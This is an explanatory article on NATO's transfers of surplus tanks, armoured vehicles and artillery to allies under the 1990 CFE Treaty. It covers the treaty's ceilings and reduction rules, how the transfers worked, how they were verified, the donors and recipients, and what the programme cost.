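# NATO's transfers of surplus weapons to allies under the CFE Treaty

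## What did the CFE Treaty limit, and why did NATO have surplus weapons?

Cascading was the transfer of surplus tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery between NATO states under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. A state with more weapons than the treaty allowed could give the excess to an ally, which would usually scrap older weapons in exchange. The treaty permitted this, but whether it suited the treaty's purpose is disputed, because several armies ended up with better equipment under an agreement meant to disarm them.

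For decades the Warsaw Pact had far more conventional weapons in Europe than NATO, and NATO's strategists feared they would have to use nuclear weapons early in any war to make up the difference. In the preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990), the signatories committed themselves to establishing a stable balance at lower levels of armament, removing disparities that endangered stability, and ending the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. The treaty therefore limited the heavy weapons that such an attack would need. It did not limit troop numbers, which a separate political agreement covered in 1992.

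### Groups, categories and national ceilings

Twenty-two states signed the treaty, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact. France disliked the idea of a treaty between two blocs, so the drafters referred to "groups of States Parties" and assigned each state to a group according to the older alliance treaty it had signed. The two groups therefore outlasted the Warsaw Pact, which its members dissolved in 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year, its share of the eastern total passed to eight successor states, which agreed at Tashkent on 15 May 1992 how to divide it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* summarises this division.

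Each group received the same limits in five categories of weapon, together known as treaty-limited equipment:

- Battle tanks are armoured vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres on a fully rotating mount.
- Armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) are armoured personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and a small class of lighter vehicles with heavy guns.
- Artillery means guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 millimetres and above.
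- Combat aircraft include reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions but not basic trainers.
- Attack helicopters are those that carry guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them.

The negotiators argued for months over these definitions. NATO at first wanted to count only vehicles of 26 tonnes or more as tanks, while the Pact proposed counting anything over 16 tonnes. NATO's higher threshold would have left some light tanks outside the limits.

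The treaty's definitions did not depend on a weapon's age or quality, so a tank from the early 1950s counted the same toward the limit as the newest one in service. A government that had to cut its tanks therefore had a strong incentive to give up the oldest, and an alliance that could pool its reductions had the same incentive across all its members.

The limits for each group added up to 78,800 weapons. The table also shows the most that any single state could hold. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), written for the American ratification debate, called this cap the "sufficiency rule". In practice, only the Soviet Union was large enough for the cap to matter.

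| Category | Limit for each group | Of these, in active units | Limit for any one state | Flank zone, each group, active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 | 4,700 |
| ACVs | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 | 5,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 | none |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 | none |

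Ground weapons above the active-unit figures had to be kept in fenced storage sites. They still counted towards the group's total, so a state could not get under its limit by putting tanks in storage.

The members of each group then divided its total among themselves, so that every state had a national ceiling in every category, which the CFE Treaty calls the "maximum level for holdings". The six eastern states set theirs in a separate treaty, signed in Budapest on 3 November 1990. It allowed the Soviet Union 13,150 tanks and 13,175 artillery pieces, slightly fewer than the CFE Treaty's cap for any one state. NATO's sixteen members settled theirs informally in Brussels shortly before the Paris signing. Every state announced its ceilings to all the others at signature, and the ceilings within a group could not add up to more than the group's limit.

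Some states held fewer weapons than their ceilings allowed. An ally could not automatically use this unused allowance, or headroom, but states in the same group could adjust their ceilings by formal notice.

### The treaty area and the flanks

The treaty's limits applied only to equipment on the member states' land between the Atlantic and the Urals, including their European islands. Equipment in the United States, Canada, or Soviet territory east of the Urals did not count toward the limits.

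Turkey was the only NATO member in Europe whose territory the boundary divided. The line starts where the 39th parallel meets Turkey's eastern border, runs west and south through Muradiye, Patnos, Karayazı, Tekman, Kemaliye, Feke and Ceyhan, and reaches the Mediterranean beyond Gözne. The treaty area covers the territory north and west of this line. It excludes the south-east, including Turkey's borders with Syria and Iraq, so no ceiling applied to weapons there. This exclusion is relevant to where some of the transferred equipment could go.

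The negotiators also wanted to stop either side from massing its forces in one place within the treaty area. They drew nested zones around central Europe, each with its own limits on ground weapons in active units. In the innermost zone, which included Germany and the Benelux countries on NATO's side, each group could have at most 7,500 tanks in such units.

The treaty set separate limits for the flank zone, which comprised the northern and southern edges of the continent. On NATO's side the zone covered Norway, Iceland, Greece and the part of Turkey inside the treaty area; on the other side it covered Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet military districts, from Leningrad to the Caucasus. States on the edges had worried that the Soviet Union would move divisions leaving Germany and Poland close to their borders. The flank figures in the table are the group totals minus the limits for the rest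 of the treaty area, so the tank limit is 20,000 less 15,300, or 4,700. A group could exceed the flank limits only temporarily, by up to 459 tanks, 723 ACVs and 420 artillery pieces. Aircraft and helicopters, which can cross a continent in hours, had no zonal limits.

### Reduction liability and the timetable

A state above its ceiling owed a definite number of reductions in each category, its reduction liability. With H for the state's holdings and C for its ceiling, the rule was:

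reduction liability ≥ (the greater of H at signature and H at entry into force) − C

Because the treaty based reductions on "the greater of" two figures, a government that shipped five hundred tanks out of Europe after signing would still have had to make reductions based on the higher number. The weapons it reduced also had to be ones it had declared present in the treaty area at signature, so it could not count scrap brought in from elsewhere.

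A state could make its required reductions in tanks and armoured combat vehicles by destroying them, converting them to civilian use, putting them on static display or using them as targets. Inspectors from other states had the right to watch. The rules for other categories of weapon differed somewhat. Moving surplus weapons out of the treaty area did not count towards the required reductions.

Weapons in museums, in research programmes or awaiting export did not count towards the treaty's limits. After signature, Czechoslovakia revised its figures and declared about 5,560 items for export, including about 300 T-72 tanks for Syria, which considerably reduced the number of weapons it had to eliminate. The United States and others objected that exports on that scale did not meet the treaty's standard of "normal practices" for the exemption. The Senate committee's report, hosted by the Federation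 of American Scientists, describes the dispute.

States had forty months to finish. Reference copies of the treaty give two different starting dates, which can confuse the arithmetic. Formal entry into force came on 9 November 1992, but the University of Oslo's copy of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* has 17 July 1992, when states began to apply the treaty provisionally. The forty months ran from July:

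- By November 1993 (16 months), each state had to complete at least 25 percent of its liability in every category.
- By November 1994 (28 months), it had to complete at least 60 percent.
- By November 1995 (40 months), it had to complete all of it, and only then did the ceilings themselves become binding.

According to a history of the reductions on the Federation of American Scientists website, all NATO states met their goals by the deadline, and both groups were under their limits in every category. But among the Soviet successor states, Belarus had run out of money for the work and missed its goals, and Armenia and Azerbaijan had reported more ACVs than the Tashkent agreement allowed them.

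### Why the eastern states had most to cut

The CFE Treaty set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, so the Pact had to cut more because it had more equipment. Before the negotiations began, it had about 2.7 times as much treaty-limited equipment in the area as NATO, and the Soviet Union alone had about twice as much, according to the part of the Senate committee's report that the Federation of American Scientists published as *9. Inspections and Verification*. Western governments entered the talks wanting the Pact to give up roughly five tanks for every one of theirs, and they intended to make only minimal reductions themselves.

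The committee expected the former Pact states to reduce about 33,500 weapons, 23,500 of them Soviet, and NATO to reduce about 12,000, all ground weapons and some 13 percent of the alliance's stock. About 10,000 of NATO's 12,000 were East German weapons that the Federal Republic had acquired with unification in October 1990, which left roughly 2,000 for the alliance as it stood before unification. NATO did not have to cut any aircraft, and could have added 954 combat aircraft and 281 attack helicopters without reaching its limits. Richard Falkenrath later reached much the same conclusion in his encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*, writing that the steep cuts fell on Soviet forces and that NATO's were "little affected".

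The Soviet number would have been much higher if Moscow had not moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and ACVs east of the Urals before it signed. American officials had told the Senate committee to expect about 100,000 Soviet weapons to be destroyed. The committee thought Moscow had moved the equipment partly because of its own troop cuts and its withdrawal agreements with eastern European governments, and partly to keep it from being destroyed under the treaty. The Soviet government later pledged to eliminate at least 14,500 of the withdrawn weapons. NATO could also keep surplus weapons from being destroyed by moving them, and unlike Moscow it could do this after signing.

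### Why some allies had too much and others had old equipment

Excluding the East German stock, NATO as a whole was only slightly over its limits. Cascading still became a large undertaking because each government had to stay within its own national ceiling, and some held more weapons than their ceilings allowed while others had room for more.

The United States is the clearest case. Throughout the Cold War it kept several divisions in Europe and stored equipment there for troops who would fly in during a crisis. The history on the Federation of American Scientists' site gives the U.S. ceilings, liability at signature, and aircraft and helicopter holdings. The ground holdings in this table are the ceiling plus the liability.

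| Category | US holdings | US ceiling | US reduction liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 5,904 | 4,006 | 1,898 |
| ACVs | 5,747 | 5,372 | 375 |
| Artillery | 2,601 | 2,492 | 109 |
| Combat aircraft | 334 | 784 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 341 | 518 | 0 |

Nearly a third of the American tanks in Europe were surplus, compared with about 6 percent of the ACVs and 4 percent of the artillery. The United States was well below its limits for aircraft and helicopters. Its total liability of 2,382 weapons exceeded the roughly 2,000 that the Senate committee thought the old alliance needed to lose altogether. The committee's figure is a round estimate, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that NATO's problem was as much the distribution of its weapons as their number.

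The United States did not need the surplus weapons. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told the committee in July 1991 that American troop numbers there would fall to 150,000 by 1995, from more than 326,000 less than four years earlier. The army's presence there was to shrink from between five and six divisions to two. Shipping the extra tanks home would not have removed the obligation to reduce them, so the United States had to either do so in Europe or find an ally to take them.

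Some allies wanted the surplus weapons. The United States intended most of its surplus for Turkey, Greece, Spain and Portugal, which still had older weapons than the ones it was giving up. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Senate report describes the American surplus as "less modern equipment", but it was an improvement for the armies receiving it. The committee noted that newer weapons could move to the allies with the oldest stocks, that only the oldest weapons in each category would need to be destroyed, and that the transfers would "modernize and strengthen NATO". If the transfers went through as planned, the treaty would not require the United States to destroy any weapons, while the Soviet Union would have to destroy about 23,000, a ratio the committee did not expect arms control to produce again.

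Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*. The United States and its NATO allies announced the same day that they would suspend their participation from 7 December 2023, though several, including Turkey, did not formally do so until 2024.

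## How did giving weapons away count as a reduction?

Strictly speaking, giving weapons away did not count as a reduction, because it is not among the methods listed in Article VIII of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*. A transfer instead lowered the number of weapons the donor had to reduce, as long as an ally in the same group notified a matching change of its own. If the ally had enough room under its national ceiling, it could take a surplus tank without anyone destroying one. Alternatively, it could accept a larger reduction liability and destroy something else.

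### The rules on ceilings

The treaty's main limits applied to whole groups of states, so if NATO had gone over its limit of 20,000 tanks, nobody could have said which member was responsible. National ceilings dealt with this problem, according to the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, which includes the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*. Article VII(7) makes each state solely responsible for staying under its own ceiling.

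Under Article VII(3), a state could change its ceiling by giving all the other parties at least 90 days' notice. It could lower its ceiling on its own, but could raise it only if its group of states stayed within the group's limits. Once a group had allocated its whole allowance, one member could raise its ceiling only if others lowered theirs by at least as much.

Article VII(6) stops an ally from using another ally's unused allowance without first raising its own ceiling. In the American analysis's example, the United States has a ceiling of 1,000 tanks and holds 500. Germany, already at its own ceiling, cannot add the other 500 unless it first raises that ceiling.

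NATO left part of its allowance unassigned. Its members' tank ceilings added up to 19,142, which was 858 below the alliance's limit of 20,000. Their ceilings were also 178 below the limit for armoured combat vehicles and 1,714 below the limit for artillery pieces. The eastern group had assigned its full allowance in every category.

Article VI's cap on any one state played no part in cascading, since even Germany's tank ceiling, the highest in NATO, was only 4,166.

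The flank limits in Article V mattered much more, because Greece and Turkey, two of the intended recipients of American tanks, were in the flank zone with Norway and Iceland. Iceland's ceilings were zero. The other three had these:

| | Battle tanks | ACVs | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1,735 | 2,534 | 1,878 |
| Norway | 170 | 225 | 527 |
| Turkey | 2,795 | 3,120 | 3,523 |
| Total of the three ceilings | 4,700 | 5,879 | 5,928 |
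| Flank limit, active units | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

The three tank ceilings added up to exactly the flank limit, so none of these countries could raise its ceiling for forces on the flank unless another lowered its own. The 858 unassigned tanks did not change this. Neither did storage, because Article IV(1) allows NATO's designated storage sites only outside the flank zone, and Article X(4) counts tanks stored anywhere else as active. Greece and Turkey could still replace as many old tanks as they liked, but they could not keep more tanks than their ceilings allowed inside the treaty area.

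### The rule that allowed transfers

Article VIII(8) is the provision behind cascading, although the word does not appear in it. It requires a state to adjust its reduction liability whenever its holdings or its ceiling change. If the adjustment is downward, one or more states in the same group must notify one of two things, either beforehand or at the same time:

- "a corresponding increase in holdings not exceeding the maximum levels for holdings"; or
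- a corresponding increase in their own reduction liability.

A NATO state could therefore pass its liability to Spain but not to Poland.

According to the analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators drafted this provision so that states could pass unwanted equipment to allies instead of destroying it. The recipients would be allies that had room under their ceilings or were willing to destroy more of their own weapons in exchange for newer or better ones. The signatories applied the provision provisionally from the day they signed, so transfers could begin before the treaty entered into force. The aim, according to the analysis, was to give each group as much opportunity to modernise as possible and to soften the effect of the reductions on individual states.

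### One tank, from donor to recipient

Suppose the United States gives Greece one tank from a unit in Germany, and Greece is already at its ceiling.

The tank first appears in the data that the United States supplied when it signed the treaty. The treaty's protocol on information exchange, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), required each state to declare its total holdings by type, as well as the holdings and peacetime location of each unit.

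When the United States gives Greece a tank, the tank moves from the American count to the Greek one. Greece notifies the other parties that its reduction liability has risen by one. At the same time or later, the United States notifies them that its own has fallen by one.

Greece now has one tank more than its ceiling allows. The ceilings do not take effect until November 1995, so Greece can keep both the new tank and an old one in service for a while. But it cannot leave all its destruction to the end, because its larger reduction liability is subject to the same 25 and 60 percent milestones as everyone else's.

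Donors also had a deadline. Without any transfers, the United States would have had to reduce 475 tanks by the first milestone, in November 1993. The Senate committee's report, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, therefore attached a condition to its forecast that the United States would not have to destroy anything: the transfers had to be completed within the first sixteen months.

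Greece then picks an older tank to destroy. Under Article VIII(5), it must be one that Greece had declared at signature, so Turkey, for example, could not have met its liability with old tanks it had always kept in the south-east. Greece sends its tank to a declared reduction site, which it may share with another state. It can also pay or persuade another state to do the work, but it remains responsible if that state does the job badly.

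The protocol on reduction describes the permitted methods in detail:

- Severing means cutting through the gun's breech ring, the gun tube, one of the trunnions (the pins on which the gun pivots) and the hull. Most states did this with torches.
- Smashing means dropping a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull has cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one.
- Deformation means crushing the hull and turret until each is at least 20 percent narrower, after cutting up the gun.
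- Explosive demolition means blowing the tank apart with charges, so that nobody can repair the hull, turret or gun.

The treaty also limited the alternatives to destruction. A state could put up to 1 percent of its tank ceiling on static display, or eight tanks if that was more. It could convert up to 5.7 percent of its ceiling to civilian use, or 150 tanks if that was more, but no more than 750. Only five Soviet designs and the German Leopard 1 were eligible for conversion. A state replacing its old American M-47s could not count turning them into bulldozers as a reduction unless the parties agreed to add the M-47 to the list of eligible tanks.

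Under Article VIII(3), the old tank stays in the Greek count until Greece has both completed the reduction procedure and notified the other parties. Greece may not refuse inspectors who want to watch the procedure. Once both steps are done, Greece is back at its ceiling and NATO's total has fallen by one old tank.

### Did a recipient with headroom have to destroy anything?

If Greece had been below its ceiling, the outcome would have depended on whether a transfer carried its own duty to destroy equipment, and American sources differ on this. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out American inspections under the treaty, wrote in its history on the Federation of American Scientists website that NATO states transferred equipment "along with the equivalent reduction liability". Read literally, this means each transferred tank came with a duty to destroy one. The Senate committee similarly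 wrote that the treaty permitted the United States to transfer equipment if the recipients agreed to reduce older equipment.

A recipient has to meet only one of the two conditions in Article VIII(8) of the treaty, and it meets the first if it has room for the weapons under its ceiling. According to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a state below its ceiling may build up to it with an ally's surplus, and the group as a whole may then have fewer weapons to reduce. The analysis also notes that many NATO members were below their ceilings in several categories.

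On a question of law, the treaty's wording and the American government's detailed reading of it should outweigh a passing phrase in a later history. A recipient with no liability of its own had to destroy only enough to stay under its ceiling:

recipient's new liability = the greater of zero and (tanks received − headroom)

A country that was 300 tanks below its treaty limit and received 1,000 more would have had to destroy 700. If it had been at least 1,000 below the limit, it would not have had to destroy any.

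It is unclear whether NATO governments agreed on a stricter rule among themselves. If they made one-for-one destruction a condition of each gift under the NATO Equipment Transfer Plan, the alliance's scheme for distributing the surplus, then the history's wording accurately describes alliance policy. But neither the history nor the Senate report cites such a rule. Both may refer only to recipients that were already at their ceilings, for which the two readings give the same result. The treaty's requirements also don't establish how much recipients actually destroyed.

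### A worked example

The choice between the two readings can determine whether a transfer reduces the number of tanks at all. Suppose a donor has 5,000 tanks and a ceiling of 4,000, so its liability is 1,000, and a recipient has 2,000 tanks. To compare ages, assume that the donor's tanks are all 10 years old and the recipient's are all 30.

| What happens | Recipient's ceiling | Tanks destroyed | Tanks in the treaty area | Tanks outside it | Average age of all tanks |
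|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2,000 or 3,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 0 | 15.7 years |
| The donor destroys 1,000 | 2,000 or 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 16.7 years |
| The recipient takes 1,000 at its ceiling | 2,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 13.3 years |
| The recipient takes 1,000 with headroom, under the treaty's rule | 3,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 0 | 15.7 years |
| The recipient takes 1,000 with headroom, under a one-for-one rule | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 13.3 years |
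| The recipient takes 1,000 with headroom, under the treaty's rule, then moves them out of the area | 3,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 15.7 years |
| The recipient takes 1,000 at its ceiling, then moves them out of the area | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 13.3 years |

If a donor with 5,000 tanks and a ceiling of 4,000 gives its surplus to a country already at its ceiling of 2,000, the recipient must scrap 1,000 of its own tanks. The two countries end up with 6,000 tanks in total, just as they would if the donor had destroyed its surplus. But the transfer lets the recipient replace half of its thirty-year-old tanks with ten-year-old ones that the donor would otherwise have scrapped.

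The recipient's headroom, meaning how far its holdings are below its treaty limit, also affects the total number of tanks. Under the treaty's rule, when the donor transfers 1,000 tanks, its holdings fall to 4,000, the recipient's rise to 3,000, and both countries comply without destroying any. The recipient could have used the same headroom to buy 1,000 new tanks, so the transfer does not let the pair exceed any limit. It does spare 1,000 tanks that the donor would otherwise have had to destroy.

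A one-for-one rule would bring the total back to 6,000. The recipient would still be 1,000 tanks below its limit, because each new tank would have replaced an old one.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole group. Without transfers, the group has to destroy the sum of its members' surpluses, but with them it has to destroy only the amount by which its members' combined holdings exceed their combined ceilings, provided that the surplus can be moved to where the headroom is. In the example, transfers reduce the number to be destroyed from 1,000 to zero. According to the American analysis, transfers could leave a group's total liability unchanged only if its members' ceilings added up to the group limits and no member had headroom, and NATO met neither condition.

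### Moving tanks out of the treaty area

The last two rows of the table apply to a recipient with territory both inside and outside the treaty area, which among NATO's European members means Turkey. The order of events matters. If the donor ships the 1,000 tanks straight to the recipient's territory outside the area, the recipient's declared holdings do not rise, so the first condition in Article VIII(8) is not met. Unless the recipient accepts the liability, the donor must still reduce 1,000 tanks from the 4,000 it has left.

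If the tanks enter the recipient's count first, the donor's liability disappears, and the recipient can then move them out of the treaty area. In the case with headroom, this leaves 6,000 tanks in the area, as if the donor had destroyed its surplus, but all 7,000 still exist. The recipient also regains its headroom and can take another shipment.

A recipient might instead move its old tanks out of the treaty area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, the American analysis of decommissioning, describes this as the likely choice for states with territory outside the area, since the treaty tightly limited how many decommissioned weapons a state could keep inside it. Removing tanks did not count toward reductions a state already owed. But the wording of Articles VIII and IX appears to let a recipient that owed no reductions and was at its ceiling of 2,000 tanks move 1,000 old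 ones out and accept 1,000 newer ones. It would then have 3,000 tanks in all, and again nobody would have destroyed any.

### How could other states follow a transfer?

The parties exchanged data at signature, thirty days after the treaty entered into force, every December after that, and once more at the end of the reduction period. Each state also had to report once a year how many weapons of each type had entered or left service. If a donor gave away 100 tanks of one type, the other parties would expect its total for that type to fall by 100 and the recipient's to rise by 100.

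Between these exchanges, a state had to notify the others within five days if a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more. A unit with 50 tanks would reach this threshold if it lost five, while a unit with 300 could lose 29 before the state had to report anything in December.

The declarations gave totals by type, and the standard forms in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text have no column for serial numbers. Other governments could use the declarations to check that the totals matched, but not to tell whether a particular tank in Greece was the one that had left Germany. Under Article XIII(3), receiving data did not imply accepting them as correct.

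Inspectors could check the declarations on the ground, but only at a sample of sites. According to the Senate report on the Federation of American Scientists website, each country had to accept inspections equal to 20 percent of its declared units and facilities in the first 120 days, and 10 percent in each of the next three years. Inspections of weapons being destroyed did not count against these quotas. The destruction of an old tank was therefore much easier to check than the handover of the tank that replaced it.

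NATO members could do only a little of the checking of each other's transfers. Each state could make up to five inspections a year within its own group, and Article XIV(3) forbids states from using these inspections to undermine the verification system. Inspections by allies also used up part of a country's quota, leaving fewer for the eastern group. Checking NATO's transfers therefore fell largely to inspectors from the eastern group.

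States had to report each year which weapons had left the treaty area and where in the area they had last been, but not where they had gone. They did not have to report weapons that left and returned within seven days. Inspectors had no right to inspect outside the area, so they could not count tanks in south-eastern Turkey.

Four months before the treaty was signed, an American study identified transfers as a problem. In *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, written at Argonne National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, Houser (1990) looked for difficulties in verifying each of the two alliances' draft provisions. His list of problem areas has separate entries for tracking NATO's own equipment, cascading, transfers, changes to ceilings and movements between zones. He concluded that the United States would need a strong tracking system to keep an overall picture of the equipment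 and to cope with so many provisions at once.

Houser expected a follow-on treaty to need stricter methods because both sides would have to make cuts and inspectors would have to track smaller numbers of weapons. He thought tagging was among the technologies such a treaty would need most. A tag on each tank would have let inspectors recognise it after it changed hands, which they could not do from the declared totals.

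He also assumed that both alliances wanted the least intrusive system possible, and that neither would accept expensive solutions or a long-term foreign presence. The negotiations confirmed this. The United States originally wanted inspections at factories and transit points, but other NATO members opposed them, and some complained that the burden would fall on Europe while American and Canadian territory stayed exempt. The Warsaw Pact proposed continuous monitoring at transit points, airfields and other entry and exit points, but later dropped its proposal for permanent inspection sites.

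## Who gave what to whom, and who paid?

Four NATO states gave 4,206 surplus weapons to six allies under the NATO Equipment Transfer Plan. The United States supplied two-thirds of them, and Greece and Turkey received about three-quarters. The recipients got the American weapons free, and a common NATO fund paid to prepare and deliver them.

### How NATO ran the plan

NATO coordinated the transfers centrally and helped pay for them. Its Infrastructure Committee and the related Payments and Progress Committee oversaw the work, according to *Conventional Arms Control* (1993) by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff kept the delivery schedule, and US European Command managed the handovers.

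The first version of the plan covered 2,578 tanks, 1,114 ACVs and 180 artillery pieces. Deliveries began in August 1992, as Block reported in the British newspaper the Independent (*Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race*, 1993). The United States finished by November 1993, the treaty's first milestone, as planned.

Donors wanted to meet their treaty ceilings without paying to destroy usable tanks. They also expected to benefit from better-armed allies, especially those with the same equipment, since armies that use the same tank can share ammunition, spare parts and training. Recipients wanted newer weapons they would otherwise have had to buy. A NATO official told the Independent that the transfers would "significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability".

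Britain neither gave nor received weapons, but it contributed to the fund that paid for transport. Its defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, defended the programme, saying it complemented NATO's adjustment to the new situation in Europe.

Arms manufacturers feared losing orders to cheap surplus equipment or having to lower their prices, according to an American defence institute's assessment reprinted in *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (Bowers, Laurance and colleagues, 1995).

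### Donors and recipients

The US Defense Department reported the final distribution on 30 August 1994:

| Recipient | Donor | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | United States | 932 | 250 | 72 |
| | Germany | 85 | 187 | 131 |
| | Italy | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| | *Total* | *1,017* | *534* | *203* |
| Greece | United States | 671 | 150 | 84 |
| | Netherlands | 169 | 0 | 171 |
| | Germany | 0 | 200 | 0 |
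| | *Total* | *840* | *350* | *255* |
| Spain | United States | 311 | 100 | 24 |
| Denmark | Germany | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | Germany | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| | United States | 0 | 136 | 0 |
| | *Total* | *92* | *136* | *0* |
| Portugal | United States | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| | Netherlands | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| | Germany | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| | *Total* | *80* | *154* | *0* |
| All recipients | United States | 1,994 | 636 | 180 |
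| | Germany | 287 | 437 | 131 |
| | Netherlands | 169 | 104 | 171 |
| | Italy | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| | **All donors** | **2,450** | **1,274** | **482** |

Greece received 840 tanks and Turkey 1,017, together about 76 percent of the 2,450 transferred. The two countries also received 69 percent of the ACVs and 95 percent of the artillery. Spain received the remaining artillery, 24 pieces.

The United States transferred 2,810 weapons, 428 more than the treaty required it to cut. Most of the excess was in armored combat vehicles, of which it transferred 636 but had to cut only 375. The treaty therefore explains most of the American transfers, and the planned cuts to the U.S. Army in Europe probably explain the rest.

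### What the weapons were

All the American tanks were M60s, a design from around 1960 with a 105-millimetre gun. About two-thirds were M60A3s, the last version, which had a laser rangefinder and a better aiming computer. The rest were older M60A1s. GAO's *Security Assistance* (1993) reproduces the Joint Chiefs' schedule, under which Greece was to receive 359 M60A1s and 312 M60A3s. Turkey's allocation at that point was 164 M60A1s and 658 M60A3s. Portugal's 80 tanks were all M60A3s, as were 260 of Spain's.

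The German and Dutch tanks were Leopard 1s, a 1960s German design with the same calibre of gun and thinner armour. The American ACVs were M113s, tracked personnel carriers that date from around 1960. The American artillery consisted of M110s, heavy self-propelled howitzers that fire a 203-millimetre shell.

All of this equipment was second-hand. The US Army had been replacing its M60s with the M1 since the early 1980s, but Greece and Turkey still had M47s and M48s, American tanks of the 1950s that originally carried 90-millimetre guns. The M60A3 was a large improvement on the M47, though the M60A1 was much less of an improvement on the M48s that Turkey had already rebuilt with 105-millimetre guns. Several recipients already used the M113, so the extra ones probably changed their armies less than the tanks did.

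When deliveries began, Greece had 1,879 tanks and Turkey had 3,928, according to figures Block cites from the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think-tank. By that count, Greece received enough tanks to replace about 45 percent of its fleet, and Turkey enough to replace about 26 percent.

### The American statute

American law already allowed the president to give surplus weapons to certain countries in and around NATO's southern flank, but it did not cover Spain or Norway, and recipients had to pay for packing and transport. Congress passed a separate law for the treaty transfers, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December 1991. The act also authorised up to $400 million to reduce the Soviet military threat, including by helping to dismantle nuclear weapons.

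The U.S. Code's *Transfer of Certain CFE Treaty-Limited Equipment to NATO Members* sets out the provisions on the treaty transfers. Their stated purposes are to strengthen NATO's forces, make allied equipment more uniform and compatible, and distribute the burden of defence better. They do not include reducing the number of weapons in Europe, although the president had to use the law's powers in a way consistent with the treaty.

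The law let the president give away tanks, ACVs and artillery "in accordance with NATO plans", but only if the Defense Department had held them in the treaty area on the day of signature. He also had to determine that American forces in the area did not need them. He could accept NATO's help with inspecting, repairing and transporting the weapons, and NATO money or services for any destruction the United States still had to carry out.

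Congress attached several conditions:

- Recipients had to follow the same rules on passing the weapons to other countries as if they had bought them, which meant getting American consent first.
- The president had to keep the value of the transfers consistent with the American policy of maintaining the military balance in the eastern Mediterranean. He had to take other NATO donors' gifts into account as well.
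- He had to notify two congressional committees at least 15 days before a transfer. For ordinary surplus gifts under the older law, the period was 30 days.
- By 1 February each year, he had to report every American transfer and explain how it served the law's purposes. The report also had to list the transfers that other states in both treaty groups had made.
- The authority expired forty months after the treaty entered into force, except for transfers already notified to Congress.

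The law required notice but not a vote. Speaking of surplus weapons generally, Lora Lumpe, co-author of a Federation of American Scientists report on surplus arms, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shares Weaponry With World, Report Says* that Congress tightly controlled the flow of new weapons, while the Pentagon had far more freedom to give away old ones.

In a memorandum of 13 February 1992, printed with the law in the U.S. Code, Bush authorized the secretary of defense to make the transfers and required him to report them. He made the secretary of state responsible for the balance in the eastern Mediterranean and for deciding whether a transfer should happen.

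In practice, the condition about the balance concerned Greece and Turkey. The United States gave Greece 72 weapons for every 100 it gave Turkey. German, Dutch and Italian gifts raised the overall ratio to 82 to 100. However, the law refers to the value of the weapons, and these ratios are based on their number, so a personnel carrier counts as much as a tank.

### Who paid for the transfers

NATO's infrastructure programme, through which members normally paid for shared facilities such as airfields and pipelines, covered the plan's costs. According to GAO, these included inspecting, repairing and transporting the weapons and, where necessary, destroying the recipient's excess equipment. The United States contributed 27.8 percent of the programme's budget.

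In December 1993, GAO put the American share of the cost of the transfer and destruction programme at about $21 million. If the United States paid 27.8 percent throughout, the whole programme cost about $76 million, or roughly $18,000 for each weapon transferred. The United States paid little more than a quarter of the costs, although it supplied two-thirds of the weapons.

According to the Joint Chiefs, transferring the equipment cost the United States less than destroying it would have. GAO did not publish their calculation, but its figures can be used to estimate roughly what destruction would have cost. The United States spent about $5.5 million to destroy 643 old tanks and artillery pieces in Italy and Germany, including $1 million to have the work in Italy finished two months early. That is about $8,600 per weapon, or $7,000 without the extra $1 million. At those rates, destroying all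 2,382 weapons in the American liability would have cost between $17 million and $20 million.

If American weapons cost as much to prepare and deliver as European ones, they accounted for about $14 million of the $21 million that the United States paid towards the NATO programme. The Joint Chiefs were therefore probably right, but the saving was only a few million dollars. M60s may have cost more to cut up than the older tanks, which would make the saving larger, but it would still be small compared with the value of the weapons.

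### What the equipment was worth

GAO's *Greece and Turkey* (1995) valued the American treaty transfers at about $940 million, with $373 million going to Greece and $567 million to Turkey. For each country, this was about a quarter of all the American military and economic assistance that GAO counted in fiscal years 1992 to 1994. The transfers were free, whereas after fiscal year 1992 all the money Washington provided to the two countries for buying American arms under its main military aid programme came as loans, no longer as grants.

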